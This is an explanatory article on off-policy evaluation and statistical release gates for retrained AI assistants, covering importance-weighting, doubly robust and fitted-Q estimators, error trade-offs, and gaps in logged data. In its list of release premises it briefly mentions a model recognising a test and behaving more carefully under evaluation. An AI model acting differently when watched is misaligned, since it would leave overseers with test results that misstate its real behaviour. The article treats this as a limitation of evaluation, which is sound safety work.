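# Off-policy evaluation and the gating of policy updates before release

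## What a release gate decides

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using data from a different rule. Release gating tests a proposed change against a fixed pass mark before it reaches users. The two are used together in systems that keep learning after launch, such as recommender systems and AI assistants whose developers retrain them on users' reactions. Each round of retraining produces a new version that is sometimes worse than the old one, so a person or a script has to decide whether to release it.

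### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to a choice of action. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the policy is the trained model, which gives every possible reply some probability. After each reply, the company records a reward, a number that stands for how well the reply served the user. In this example, the reward is 1 if the user presses the thumbs-up button and 0 if not.

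The value of a policy is the average total reward it would earn if it were in use. For a single reply, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) writes this as V(π) = E[R], where π is the policy and R the reward. The average covers chance variation in which situations arise, which action the policy picks, and how the user responds. If the assistant earns a thumbs-up on 620 of every 1,000 replies, its value is 0.62. Most conversations have several turns, and a reply that pleases the user now may cause trouble later. For long sequences, *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) uses a standard definition that adds up the rewards from all the steps, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

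Now suppose the company retrains the assistant every night on the day's feedback. The incumbent is the policy that users have now. The candidate is the retrained model that the company is thinking of releasing. The logging policy is whichever policy was in use when the company recorded its data. Often that is also the incumbent, but a log that reaches back a month may hold replies from several earlier versions. (Much of the literature calls the candidate the "target" or "evaluation" policy, and the logging policy the "behavior" policy.)

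The log contains each situation, the logging policy's reply, and the reward that followed. When the candidate would have replied differently, the log contains no reward for that reply, because no user ever saw it. Testing the candidate on users and collecting their ratings would supply the missing rewards, but Wang and colleagues note that in medicine, driving or teaching, such a trial affects real people, and a bad policy can do serious damage before the developers find out that it is bad.

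### The gate and its two errors

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) defines a gate as a rule that accepts or rejects a proposed model update before anyone uses it. Statistically, a gate is a hypothesis test in which the developer computes a score from a finite sample, compares it with a threshold chosen beforehand, and releases or blocks the candidate accordingly. The two possible errors are a false pass, which releases a harmful candidate (one that would leave users worse off than they are with the incumbent), and a false block, which stops a good one.

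Factory inspectors have long dealt with the same two errors. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, Truett (2013) calls them the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. In one example, a system should succeed 90% of the time, a success rate of 80% is unacceptable, and the testers can run 50 trials. If they allow six failures, an unacceptable system passes 10.3% of the time and a satisfactory one fails 23% of the time. If they allow seven, those rates become 19% and 12.2%. Changing the threshold lowers one risk but raises the other. Lowering both requires more trials. With 86 trials and 12 allowed failures, each risk is below 10%.

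The usual names for these errors are confusing because their meanings vary. A "type I error" means wrongly rejecting the tester's starting presumption. As Truett notes, factory inspectors presume that a batch is good, so for them it means rejecting a good batch. Military testers have traditionally presumed that a system falls short until the data show otherwise, so for them it means accepting a bad system. The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, it means a good release that the test marks as bad. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), it means a change that the test marks as an improvement although it has no real effect. The terms "false pass" and "false block" avoid this ambiguity.

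When the sample is small and noisy, the starting presumption largely determines the gate's decisions. A gate that passes a candidate unless there is clear evidence of harm will pass nearly everything, while one that requires clear evidence of improvement will block nearly everything.

Ma and Wu (2026) argue in *When Validation Stops Learning* that false blocks do harm, because a gate that accepts nothing admits no harmful updates but also keeps the learner from making progress. They ran a simulated pushing task 32 times, with new objectives arriving one after another. One strict gate, which used 2,000 test episodes for each update, admitted no updates, and final success stayed at 31.4%, the same as for a policy that never learned. A second gate made better use of the same number of episodes. It admitted 37.1% of the updates, none of which breached the requirements, and final success reached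 59.6%. A learner with no gate, which rehearsed old demonstrations while it learned new ones, reached 100%.

The result is a reason to measure the second error, but not to do without gates, because the simulator is very simple and happened to suit rehearsal. Ma and Wu propose a missed-opportunity rate, which is the share of rounds with at least one acceptable candidate in which the gate let none of them through. The rate was 60.4% for their second gate. They also give the gate a third outcome, deferral, for when the evidence is inconclusive.

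Sunaryono found the same trade-off on real data, using models that make predictions from tabular data. On 11 datasets, when a rule accepted every update with a better validation score, 19.1% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on data that wasn't used to choose them. A stricter gate cut this to 1.1%, but let through only 24.9 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, compared with 59.5 for the lenient rule. Across all the data collections, the stricter gate kept between 34% and 80% of the worthwhile updates. Sunaryono counts a tie as a failure, so some of the 19.1% did no harm beyond the trouble of swapping models.

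### What the error rates imply for users

How many harmful updates reach users depends on the gate and also on what the developers feed into it. Suppose that 10% of candidates are harmful, and that the gate blocks 90% of those while passing 95% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are harmful, and 10 of these slip through. Of the 900 good ones, 855 pass. Users therefore receive 865 updates, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are harmful. In general, the harmful share of released updates is

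h·f / (h·f + (1 − h)·g)

where h is the share of candidates that are harmful, f the probability that a harmful candidate passes, and g the probability that a good one passes. This is Bayes' rule, and h is the base rate.

Whether a rate of 1.2% is tolerable depends on how often the gate runs. The software company Cursor can ship an updated version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A developer who tested a candidate every five hours all year would test about 1,750. At the error rates above, which are made up for the example and are not Cursor's, about 175 would be harmful, and about 17 of those would reach users. The gate would also stop about 79 good candidates, a third of all those it stopped.

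The base rate can change while the gate stays the same. If something goes wrong in training and 30% of candidates become harmful, the harmful share with the same gate is 4.3%, or about 53 harmful releases a year. In a system that keeps learning, a released candidate also becomes the incumbent, so after a false pass the next candidate is compared with a worse model.

Developers rarely know the base rate, but they can estimate it from their own history. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this for A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users. They collected published figures for the share of tested ideas that truly helped, which was 33% at Microsoft, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb's search team. With a 10% success rate, the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, they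 found that 22% of the statistically significant "wins" are false, compared with the 5% many people would expect. If the test has only a 20% chance of detecting a real improvement, 53% of the wins are false.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1.2% above, because a false win here is a change that does nothing, and most such changes are not harmful. The ideas also came mostly from people redesigning products, and automatic retraining could have a higher or lower success rate.

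### Four kinds of evidence

The score that a gate compares with its threshold can come from four kinds of evidence. In order of how far they expose users to the candidate, they are:

- A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases on which the candidate must not do worse than the incumbent.
- A value estimate from logged data, which is what off-policy evaluation produces, reweights the recorded rewards by how likely the candidate would have been to give the recorded replies.
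- In a shadow run the candidate processes live traffic, but users see only the incumbent's answers.
- A canary release gives the candidate to a small share of real users before the rest.

| Evidence | Exposure of users | Does it observe the candidate's own outputs? | Does it observe real users' reactions to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | None | Yes, on the fixed cases | No |
| Value estimate from logged data | None, though it draws on past users' records | No, only the candidate's probability of giving replies already on record | No, the recorded reactions are to the logging policy's replies |
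| Shadow run | The candidate processes users' live messages, but they never see its answers | Yes, on current traffic | No |
| Canary release | A small share of users receive its answers | Yes | Yes, from that share and for as long as the trial lasts |

The value estimate uses real users' reactions to another model's replies, and it works because the candidate might also have given some of those replies. Regression suites and shadow runs produce the candidate's own replies, but no user reacts to them, so something else has to judge them, such as an answer key or a second model.

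The same holds for replay simulation, which is similar to a shadow run, but the candidate answers recorded past conversations in place of the original model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut recorded conversations off after a user's message and had the candidate write the next reply. They note that this may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns.

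Only the canary release shows both the candidate's outputs and users' reactions to them, but it exposes some users to the candidate's faults. The damage is proportional to the canary's share of traffic. In an example from Google, a faulty release fails on 20% of requests, and a canary that takes 5% of the traffic keeps the overall failure rate at 1%.

### From "it passed" to "it is safe to release"

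A developer who releases a candidate because it passed the gate is inferring that it is safe to release. "Safe" here means that users will not be worse off than with the incumbent by more than the developer has agreed to tolerate. Inferring what will happen to users after release from a score on one sample at one time requires six premises.

1. The data cover what the candidate would do. If the retrained assistant now gives long answers to medical questions, the test includes such questions and such answers.
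2. The result is not luck. A fresh sample of the same kind would very probably lead to the same verdict.
3. Reuse has not worn out the test. The developers have not tried so many candidates against the same data that one of them was bound to pass.
4. The score measures what matters. When the assistant collects more thumbs-up, its users really are better served.
5. The candidate behaves under test as it does in use. It does not, for instance, recognise a test and answer more carefully.
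6. Conditions after release resemble those tested. Users bring similar questions, and they go on doing so once they have got used to the new model.

People who build such tests name most of these premises, usually as limitations. Williams and colleagues object that ordinary pre-release evaluations cover too little, use unrepresentative prompts and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. They list grader accuracy and changes in how people use the product among the limits of their own method. Ma and Wu give their gate a statistical guarantee, but they say it does not cover later drift in conditions or tasks outside the protected set. Wang and colleagues illustrate the sixth premise with a medicine or vaccine that researchers first test on young, healthy people, although doctors will also want to know how it works in the elderly.

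The argument needs all six premises. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 0.95^6, or about 74%. If any premise were false, the pass would no longer be enough to show that the candidate is safe, though this would not mean that the candidate is harmful.

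## Estimating a candidate's value from logged data

Suppose the chat assistant can answer a certain question with either a short answer (reply A) or a step-by-step guide (reply B). The logging policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the candidate does the reverse. Users press the thumbs-up button after 50% of A replies and 70% of B replies, so the candidate's true value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66.

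The developers don't know these success rates. They have a log of 100 replies, with 76 A's (38 thumbs-up) and 24 B's (17 thumbs-up). The plain average reward in the log is 0.55, which estimates the logging policy's value (0.54), not the candidate's. To estimate the candidate's value, the developers need to correct for how often each policy gives each reply, predict the missing rewards, or do both.

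### Reweighting the log

Let q(x, a) be the average reward after action a in situation x, π the candidate and π₀ the logging policy. The candidate's value is

V(π) = E_x[ Σ_a π(a|x) · q(x, a) ]

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a|x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the logging policy's choices:

V(π) = E_x[ Σ_a π₀(a|x) · w(x, a) · q(x, a) ] = E_π₀[ w·r ], where w(x, a) = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

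The ratio w, called the importance weight, is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B in the example. The weighted average under the logging policy is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.66, which equals the candidate's value. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

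*A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) sets out three conditions that the identity needs. The first is overlap, because the log has no rewards to reweight for an action that the logging policy never takes. The second is that each reward depends on the action taken in that situation, not on what other users received. The third is that nothing missing from the log influenced both the choice of action and the reward. This last condition holds when a computer draws the action at random, using probabilities that depend only on recorded information. It can fail if, for example, staff take over conversations with angry customers and nobody records why.

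Replacing the expectation with an average over the n records gives the inverse-propensity estimator. (The propensity is the logging policy's probability of the action it took.)

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

For the example log, the estimate is (38 × 0.25 + 17 × 4)/100 = 0.775, well above the true 0.66. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many such logs would be 0.66, but this log happens to contain 24 B's instead of the expected 20, and every B counts four times. Across many logs of 100 replies, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.135, so an error of 0.115 is ordinary. If 100 users were given the candidate instead, their average rating would have a standard deviation of only 0.047.

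The estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a success rate. If a log of ten replies includes three successful B's, for example, the estimate is at least 1.2.

A common remedy is to cap the weights at some maximum M. With M = 2 in the example, the standard deviation falls to 0.066, but the average estimate also falls, to 0.38, because the cap halves the contribution of the reply the candidate favors. Lowering M reduces variance but increases bias.

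### Self-normalising

Under the logging policy, the weights have an average of exactly 1, since Σ_a π₀(a|x) · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) = 1. In the example log they average 1.15. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, use a departure from 1 as a warning sign, because an error in the weights usually comes with an error in the weighted rewards. They then remove much of that error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

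V̂_SN = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights sum to 76 × 0.25 + 24 × 4 = 115, and the estimate is 77.5/115 = 0.674. The surplus of B's now raises both the numerator and the denominator.

The result is a weighted average of rewards that users gave, so it can't fall outside their range. If the developers add 1 to every reward, the self-normalised estimate rises by 1, as the true value does, while the inverse-propensity estimate for this log rises by 1.15. Self-normalising introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. In the example, the bias is about 0.001, and the standard deviation drops from 0.135 to about 0.083.

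In simulations from the thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalising reduced the error when some weights were very large, made little difference in other settings, and slightly increased the error in a few.

There is also a slightly better correction for large logs. It subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

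V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

This is unbiased for any β chosen in advance, because the weights average 1. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that, in large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the candidate's value. The best β is Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which usually differs from that value. In the example it is 0.713, which gives an estimate of 0.668, but the variance is only about 1% lower than with self-normalising. Jeunen and Gupta expect a larger gap when the two policies differ a lot, but they regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small logs.

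### Effective sample size

Large weights mean that a few records dominate the estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims give an approximate variance for the self-normalised estimator:

Var(V̂_SN) ≈ Σ wᵢ²(rᵢ − V̂_SN)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

If the squared deviations (rᵢ − V̂_SN)² are about the same size, σ², for records with large and small weights, this becomes σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². An ordinary average of m equally weighted records has variance σ²/m. Equating the two gives the effective sample size:

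n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the example log, the effective sample size is 115² / (76 × 0.25² + 24 × 4²) = 13,225/388.75, or about 34. The 100 logged replies carry about as much information about the candidate as 34 of its own replies would. The effective sample size would be 100 if the two policies were identical, because every weight would be 1, and close to 1 if one record had nearly all the weight. The formula uses only the weights, so developers can calculate it before looking at any rewards.

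### Predicting the missing rewards

The direct method dispenses with weights. The developers fit a reward model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward for any action in any situation, and then average its predictions over the actions the candidate would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ q̂(xᵢ, π), where q̂(x, π) = Σ_a π(a|x) · q̂(x, a)

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. Its estimate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58.

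This estimate varies little from log to log because no record counts four times, and it doesn't require knowing the logging policy's probabilities. But it is only as accurate as the reward model, which here is wrong about the reply that matters most. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, explain that this tends to happen because developers fit the reward model without regard to the candidate, so it may be most accurate for actions that the candidate rarely takes.

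With only two possible replies, the developers could use the success rates in the log, 38/76 and 17/24, which would give an estimate of 0.667. A real assistant writes free text, and hardly any two replies are the same, so the model has to generalise from replies in the log to similar ones. Uehara and colleagues point out that generalising is also an advantage when the reward follows a simple pattern, such as a linear function of a few features, because the direct method can then work with less overlap than importance weighting needs.

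### Combining a model with weights

Dudík and colleagues combined the two approaches, adapting a formula that statisticians had proposed for regression in 1976. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it by the model's errors on the log, reweighted to suit the candidate:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ [ q̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

In the example, the model correctly predicted 38 successes for the 76 A's, so they need no correction. It predicted 14.4 successes for the 24 B's, but there were 17. Multiplying the surplus of 2.6 by the weight of 4 and dividing by 100 gives a correction of 0.104, which raises the estimate from 0.58 to 0.684.

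The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. The proof assumes that the developers fixed the model and the propensities without using the evaluation records.

- If the model is right, rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) averages zero for every situation and action. Multiplying it by a wrong weight still gives zero on average. What remains is the average of q(x, π), which is V(π).
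- If the propensities are right, the identity for importance weights applies to the predictions as well as to the rewards, so the average of w·q̂(x, a) over the log equals the average of q̂(x, π). The two terms containing q̂ cancel, however wrong the model is. What remains is the average of w·r, which is V(π).

When both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average, over the candidate's choices, of the product

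(q̂ − q) × (1 − π₀/π̂₀)

where π̂₀ is the probability that the developers believe the logging policy had. Suppose they believe it gave B 30% of the time instead of 20%. Averaged over many logs, the inverse-propensity estimate would be 0.488, the model alone would still give 0.58, and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.633, the closest to 0.66.

The product can also increase the error. If the developers believe that the logging policy gave B only 5% of the time, the weight on each B becomes 16, and the doubly robust estimate averages 0.90, with three times the error of the model alone. Dudík and colleagues therefore say that none of the three estimators is best in every case.

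The researchers compared the estimators on nine public classification datasets, with between 214 and 20,000 examples. They trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its error rate on fully labelled test data. They then estimated that error rate knowing only whether one randomly chosen label was correct for each example, and repeated the random choice 500 times. The inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust ones varied less. The direct method had a large bias because a linear model couldn't capture the pattern of errors. However, the test favoured propensity weighting, since the researchers had set the propensities and knew them exactly.

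The table shows how the four methods perform in the two-reply example. The last two columns give the standard deviation across many logs, assuming that the propensities are known and the reward model always predicts 0.5 and 0.6.

| Estimator | Estimate from this log | Bias | Standard deviation, 100 replies | Standard deviation, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.775 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.014 |
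| Self-normalised | 0.674 | About −0.001 with 100 replies | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| Direct model | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.008 |

With 100 replies, the wrong model is about as accurate as the better weighted estimators, because its constant error of 0.08 is about the size of their random error. With 10,000 replies, its error is still 0.08, while theirs has fallen to about 0.008.

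### Keeping the training data separate

The candidate, too, must be independent of the records on which the developers evaluate it. Otherwise, the evaluation can suffer from what Swaminathan and Joachims call propensity overfitting. In their example, restated here in terms of rewards, there are k situations and k actions, and the logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The right action earns 2 and any other earns 1. Suppose no situation occurs twice in the log, and a learner produces a policy that repeats the logged action in each situation. Every record then has a weight of k, so the inverse-propensity estimate is at least k, although no policy can be worth more than 2. The self-normalised estimate would stay between 1 and 2.

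A company that retrains its assistant every night on the day's feedback should set aside part of the log for evaluation before training starts. Jiang and Li (2016) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the candidate and the reward model can share training data, as long as neither uses the evaluation records.

Uehara and colleagues report that splitting the data also lets developers use flexible models, such as random forests and neural networks, whose errors shrink rather slowly as the data grow. The bias of the doubly robust estimator is a product of two errors, so if each shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which random error falls.

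### Sequences of decisions

Over several turns, each reply also affects what the user writes next. Let sₜ be the state at turn t (the conversation so far, for a chat assistant), aₜ the reply, rₜ the reward and H the number of turns. The ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ) is the importance weight for a single turn. The whole-trajectory estimator multiplies these ratios together and applies the product to the total reward:

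V̂ = average over conversations of (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H) · Σₜ γ^(t−1) rₜ

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and those of the user's messages. The probabilities of the user's messages are the same under both policies, given the same conversation up to that point, so they cancel in the ratio and the developers don't need a model of how users behave. But the weights soon become extreme. If the assistant faces the choice between A and B three times, a conversation with three B's has a weight of 64 and one with three A's has a weight of 1/64. The variance can grow exponentially with the number of turns.

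Precup and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each reward its own weight:

V̂ = average over conversations of Σₜ γ^(t−1) (ρ₁…ρₜ) rₜ

A reward at turn 1 can't depend on what the assistant says at turn 3. Given everything up to turn 1, the later ratios average 1, so leaving them out of that reward's weight doesn't change the expected value and usually reduces noise. This per-decision estimator doesn't help if users rate only the conversation as a whole, because the single reward then comes at the end and must be weighted by every ratio.

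Precup and colleagues tested these estimators on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The policy under evaluation chose the first action 80% of the time. The logging policy chose it 20% of the time in one condition, as in the two-reply example, and 50% of the time in the other. Ordinary whole-trajectory weighting converged slowly and had high variance, and self-normalising made it much better. Per-decision weighting did relatively well over the long run with the 50/50 log, but poorly with the 20/80 log. A self-normalised per-decision version did surprisingly badly in both conditions.

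Jiang and Li nevertheless call self-normalised per-decision weighting the most practical member of this family. Differences in normalisation may account for some of the disagreement. Precup and colleagues divide by one sum of weights over all steps, while Jiang and Li divide each step's weights by their average at that step.

Jiang and Li also extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. Let Q̂(s, a) be a model's prediction of the total reward from now on if the assistant gives reply a in state s and then follows the candidate. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the candidate's replies. Starting from zero after the last turn and working backwards, the estimate at turn t is

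Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

and the final estimate is the average of D₁ over the conversations. This treats every turn as a one-step problem whose reward includes the estimate for the rest of the conversation. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision weighting. A good Q̂ removes much of the noise that comes from the logging policy's random choices, but even a perfect one leaves the randomness in users' ratings and in what they write next, which the weights still magnify.

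In experiments, Jiang and Li used their estimator in a procedure that accepts a new policy only if it looks safe. With their estimator, the procedure accepted more good policies than with importance weighting alone, and protected equally well against bad ones. A release gate with the same results would wrongly block fewer candidates without wrongly releasing more.

### Fitted Q evaluation

The direct method also has a version for sequences, which avoids products of weights altogether. It relies on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a reply is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

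Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, π) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and Q(s′, π) averages over the replies the candidate would give there. Fitted Q evaluation starts with Q̂ = 0. In each round, it computes r + γQ̂(s′, π) for every logged turn, then fits a new model Q̂ to predict these numbers from s and a. The first model predicts the immediate reward, the second predicts rewards over two turns, and so on. Finally, the developers average Q̂(s₁, π) over the opening states.

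Each round is an ordinary prediction problem, so any standard regression method will do. The developers don't need the logging policy's probabilities, but they must assume that the state contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov property). The model class must also be able to represent the true Q and satisfy a stricter condition called Bellman completeness, which requires that for every Q̂ in the class, the function that the next round tries to fit is also in the class. Uehara and colleagues note that enlarging the class doesn't necessarily bring it closer to meeting this condition, because the updates of the added functions must also be in the class. Using a more powerful neural network therefore may not solve the problem.

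Choosing the settings for estimating Q is also difficult because a log contains no correct values of Q to compare the estimates with. In ordinary prediction, developers can compare models on held-out answers. Instead of estimating Q, developers can model how users respond and then simulate conversations with the candidate. They can test the simulator directly on held-out data, but predicting a user's next message is usually harder than predicting a single number.

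### Ratios of state visits

Another way to avoid long products is to compare how often the two policies visit each state. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, write the average reward per step as

E_π₀[ (d_π(s)/d_π₀(s)) · (π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) · r ]

where d_π(s) is the long-run share of time that policy π spends in state s. Each record needs just two ratios, however long the sequence.

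In one example, the states form a circle. The logging policy usually moves clockwise, and the candidate moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Whole-trajectory weights have exponentially large variance because a long clockwise walk is very unlikely under the candidate. But by symmetry both policies spend the same share of time in each state, so the ratio of their state distributions is always 1 and only the weight for a single move remains.

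In most problems nobody knows the ratio of visits, even when the logging policy is known exactly, so the developers have to estimate it. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, in the long run, arrivals in each state must balance visits to it. They look for a function w(s) that restores this balance in the reweighted log. Since a log may contain only one arrival in a given state, they don't check every state separately. They use a set of test functions f and choose the w that makes the largest imbalance,

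E_π₀[ (w(s) · π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − w(s′)) · f(s′) ],

as small as possible. If the test functions include the candidate's true value function, the largest remaining imbalance is an upper limit on the error in the estimated value, apart from sampling error. The developers don't know that function, so they need a set rich enough to contain it.

The method assumes the Markov property and that users' responses to a given state and reply stay the same throughout. It also requires the logging policy to reach every state the candidate would. When these assumptions hold, even one long sequence can be enough to estimate the candidate's value. Uehara and colleagues also describe a doubly robust combination, which converges to the right value if either the visit ratios or the Q-function is estimated well.

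For a chat assistant, the gain depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the entire conversation so far, it can be reached by only one route, and the ratio of visits is again the product of all the earlier weights, as Uehara and colleagues show for any state that records the full history. To benefit, the developers must summarise conversations so that many share a state, for example by topic and by whether the user's problem is solved. They must then assume that the summary omits nothing that affects later rewards.

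### Choosing an estimator

For single decisions, *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) lists inverse-propensity, self-normalised and especially doubly robust estimators as the usual choices in practice, with sample splitting to limit overfitting. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), most statistical results assume that the logging policy is known. A company can usually meet this assumption for its own assistant if it records the probability of each reply when the reply is generated. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct the probabilities later, and errors in them affect every estimator that uses weights.

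Sequences have no equally clear default method. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) complained in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had tested their methods under such different conditions that practitioners could hardly tell which would be reliable for their own problem. The methods' assumptions give some guidance. Per-decision weighting suits short conversations with recorded probabilities. Fitted Q evaluation and visit ratios become more attractive as conversations get longer, if the developers can define a state they trust.

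## What logged data cannot show

Treating a candidate policy as safe to release because it passed off-policy evaluation assumes that the logged data cover what the candidate would do. This assumption can fail even when the log is enormous, because the logging policy may never have given the candidate's replies, or may have given them for reasons that nobody recorded.

### Replies missing from the log

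Suppose that the chat assistant from the previous section learns something new overnight. Besides the short answer (A) and the step-by-step guide (B), it now sometimes asks a clarifying question (C), which the logging policy never did. The candidate gives A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. Its value is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × q_C = 0.45 + 0.3 × q_C

where q_C is the share of users who would press the thumbs-up button after C. The value could be anything from 0.45 to 0.75. The incumbent's value is 0.54, so the candidate is an improvement if q_C is above 0.3 and a step backwards if it is below. A log of A's and B's contains no information about q_C, whatever its length. A world in which every user likes C and a world in which nobody does would produce the same log. Statisticians call such a value unidentified.

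The inverse-propensity estimate converges to 0.45 because it counts the reward of every missing reply as zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimator's bias equals minus the expected reward from the unlogged actions, so the bias here is −0.3 × q_C. Capping the weights can reduce noise but doesn't correct this bias.

Missing replies are in effect scored as 0, so the direction of the error depends on the company's scoring scale. If a thumbs-up earns 1 and anything else 0, missing replies count as failures, and the gate will tend to block the candidate. If a complaint earns −1 and anything else 0, they count as perfect, and the gate will tend to pass it. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of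 the time, its estimate can be as high as the good policy's, even with infinite data.

Self-normalising doesn't solve the problem either. The weights now average 0.7, so the estimate becomes 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, which amounts to assuming that C does as well as the candidate's other replies. But in a large log, the shortfall of the average weight from 1 is the share of the candidate's replies that the logging policy could not have given. Sachdeva and colleagues call this share the support divergence and study three ways of dealing with it:

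- The developers can forbid the candidate any reply that the logging policy never gave. This rules out a good new reply even if the log contains many similar ones. After several rounds of retraining, the system would also have to consult a whole series of earlier policies before each reply.
- They can fill the gaps with a reward model. The bias then depends on the model's errors for exactly those replies on which nobody can check it.
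- They can consider only policies with a small support divergence. This worked particularly well in the researchers' experiments on learning from logs.

A release gate that forbids new replies or limits the support divergence favors candidates that resemble the incumbent. An update that only repeats logged replies more often is easy to evaluate from the log, but new behavior is the hardest to evaluate this way, even though it most needs testing.

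### Replies that are merely rare

A language model usually gives almost any text some tiny probability, so overlap often holds on paper. But a reply that the logging policy gives once in 10,000 conversations may be missing from the log all the same. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, worked out how much accuracy any estimator can achieve. They assume n independent records, a finite set of actions, known probabilities for both policies, and average rewards between 0 and R_max. They judge an estimator by its mean squared error in the problem that suits it least. For every set of actions B, this error is at least

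¼ × max( R_max² · π(B)² · p_B, V₁/n )

where π(B) is the candidate's probability of choosing an action in B, and p_B is the probability that the log contains no such action. V₁ = Σ_a π(a)²σ²(a)/π₀(a) measures the noise in the rewards, where σ²(a) is the largest variance that the reward for action a may have.

Suppose the candidate gives C 30% of the time, the logging policy gives it once in 10,000 conversations, and the log has 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no C, and the bound implies a root mean squared error of at least 0.09. For comparison, the candidate and incumbent differed by 0.12 in the two-reply example.

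The same researchers show that when the number of records is at most the square root of the number of possible actions, the worst-case error stays large for some candidate policies. With a million possible replies and 1,000 records, their argument gives a typical error of at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results assume nothing about similarities between replies. A reward model that generalises from one reply to another can do better, provided similar replies earn similar rewards.

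### Long conversations and long replies

Even when every reply is common, sequences of replies can be rare. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two replies with a fair coin at each turn, while the candidate gives the first reply 80% of the time. The weight for one turn is 1.6 or 0.4. These average 1, but their squares average

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

Each further turn multiplies the average squared weight by 1.36, so the average is 1.36^20, or about 469, for 20-turn sessions. In a large log, the effective sample size is roughly the number of sessions divided by this average, so 100,000 sessions of 20 turns have an effective sample size of about 210. For 100,000 sessions of 40 turns, the effective sample size is less than one.

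The candidate would give the first reply 16 times in an average session, but only about 590 of the 100,000 logged sessions contain it at least 16 times. A session with exactly 16 has a weight of 47, while a session with ten of each reply, the most common kind in the log, has a weight of about 0.01.

Text makes the problem much worse. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with its own probability. If the candidate gives every token in a 500-token reply a probability 1% higher than the logging policy did, the reply's weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. If every probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 1/150.

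*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) analyses what this does to the doubly robust estimator. In most samples, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the correction vanishes and the estimate relies on the reward model, including its mistakes. Occasionally, a huge weight makes the estimate very inaccurate.

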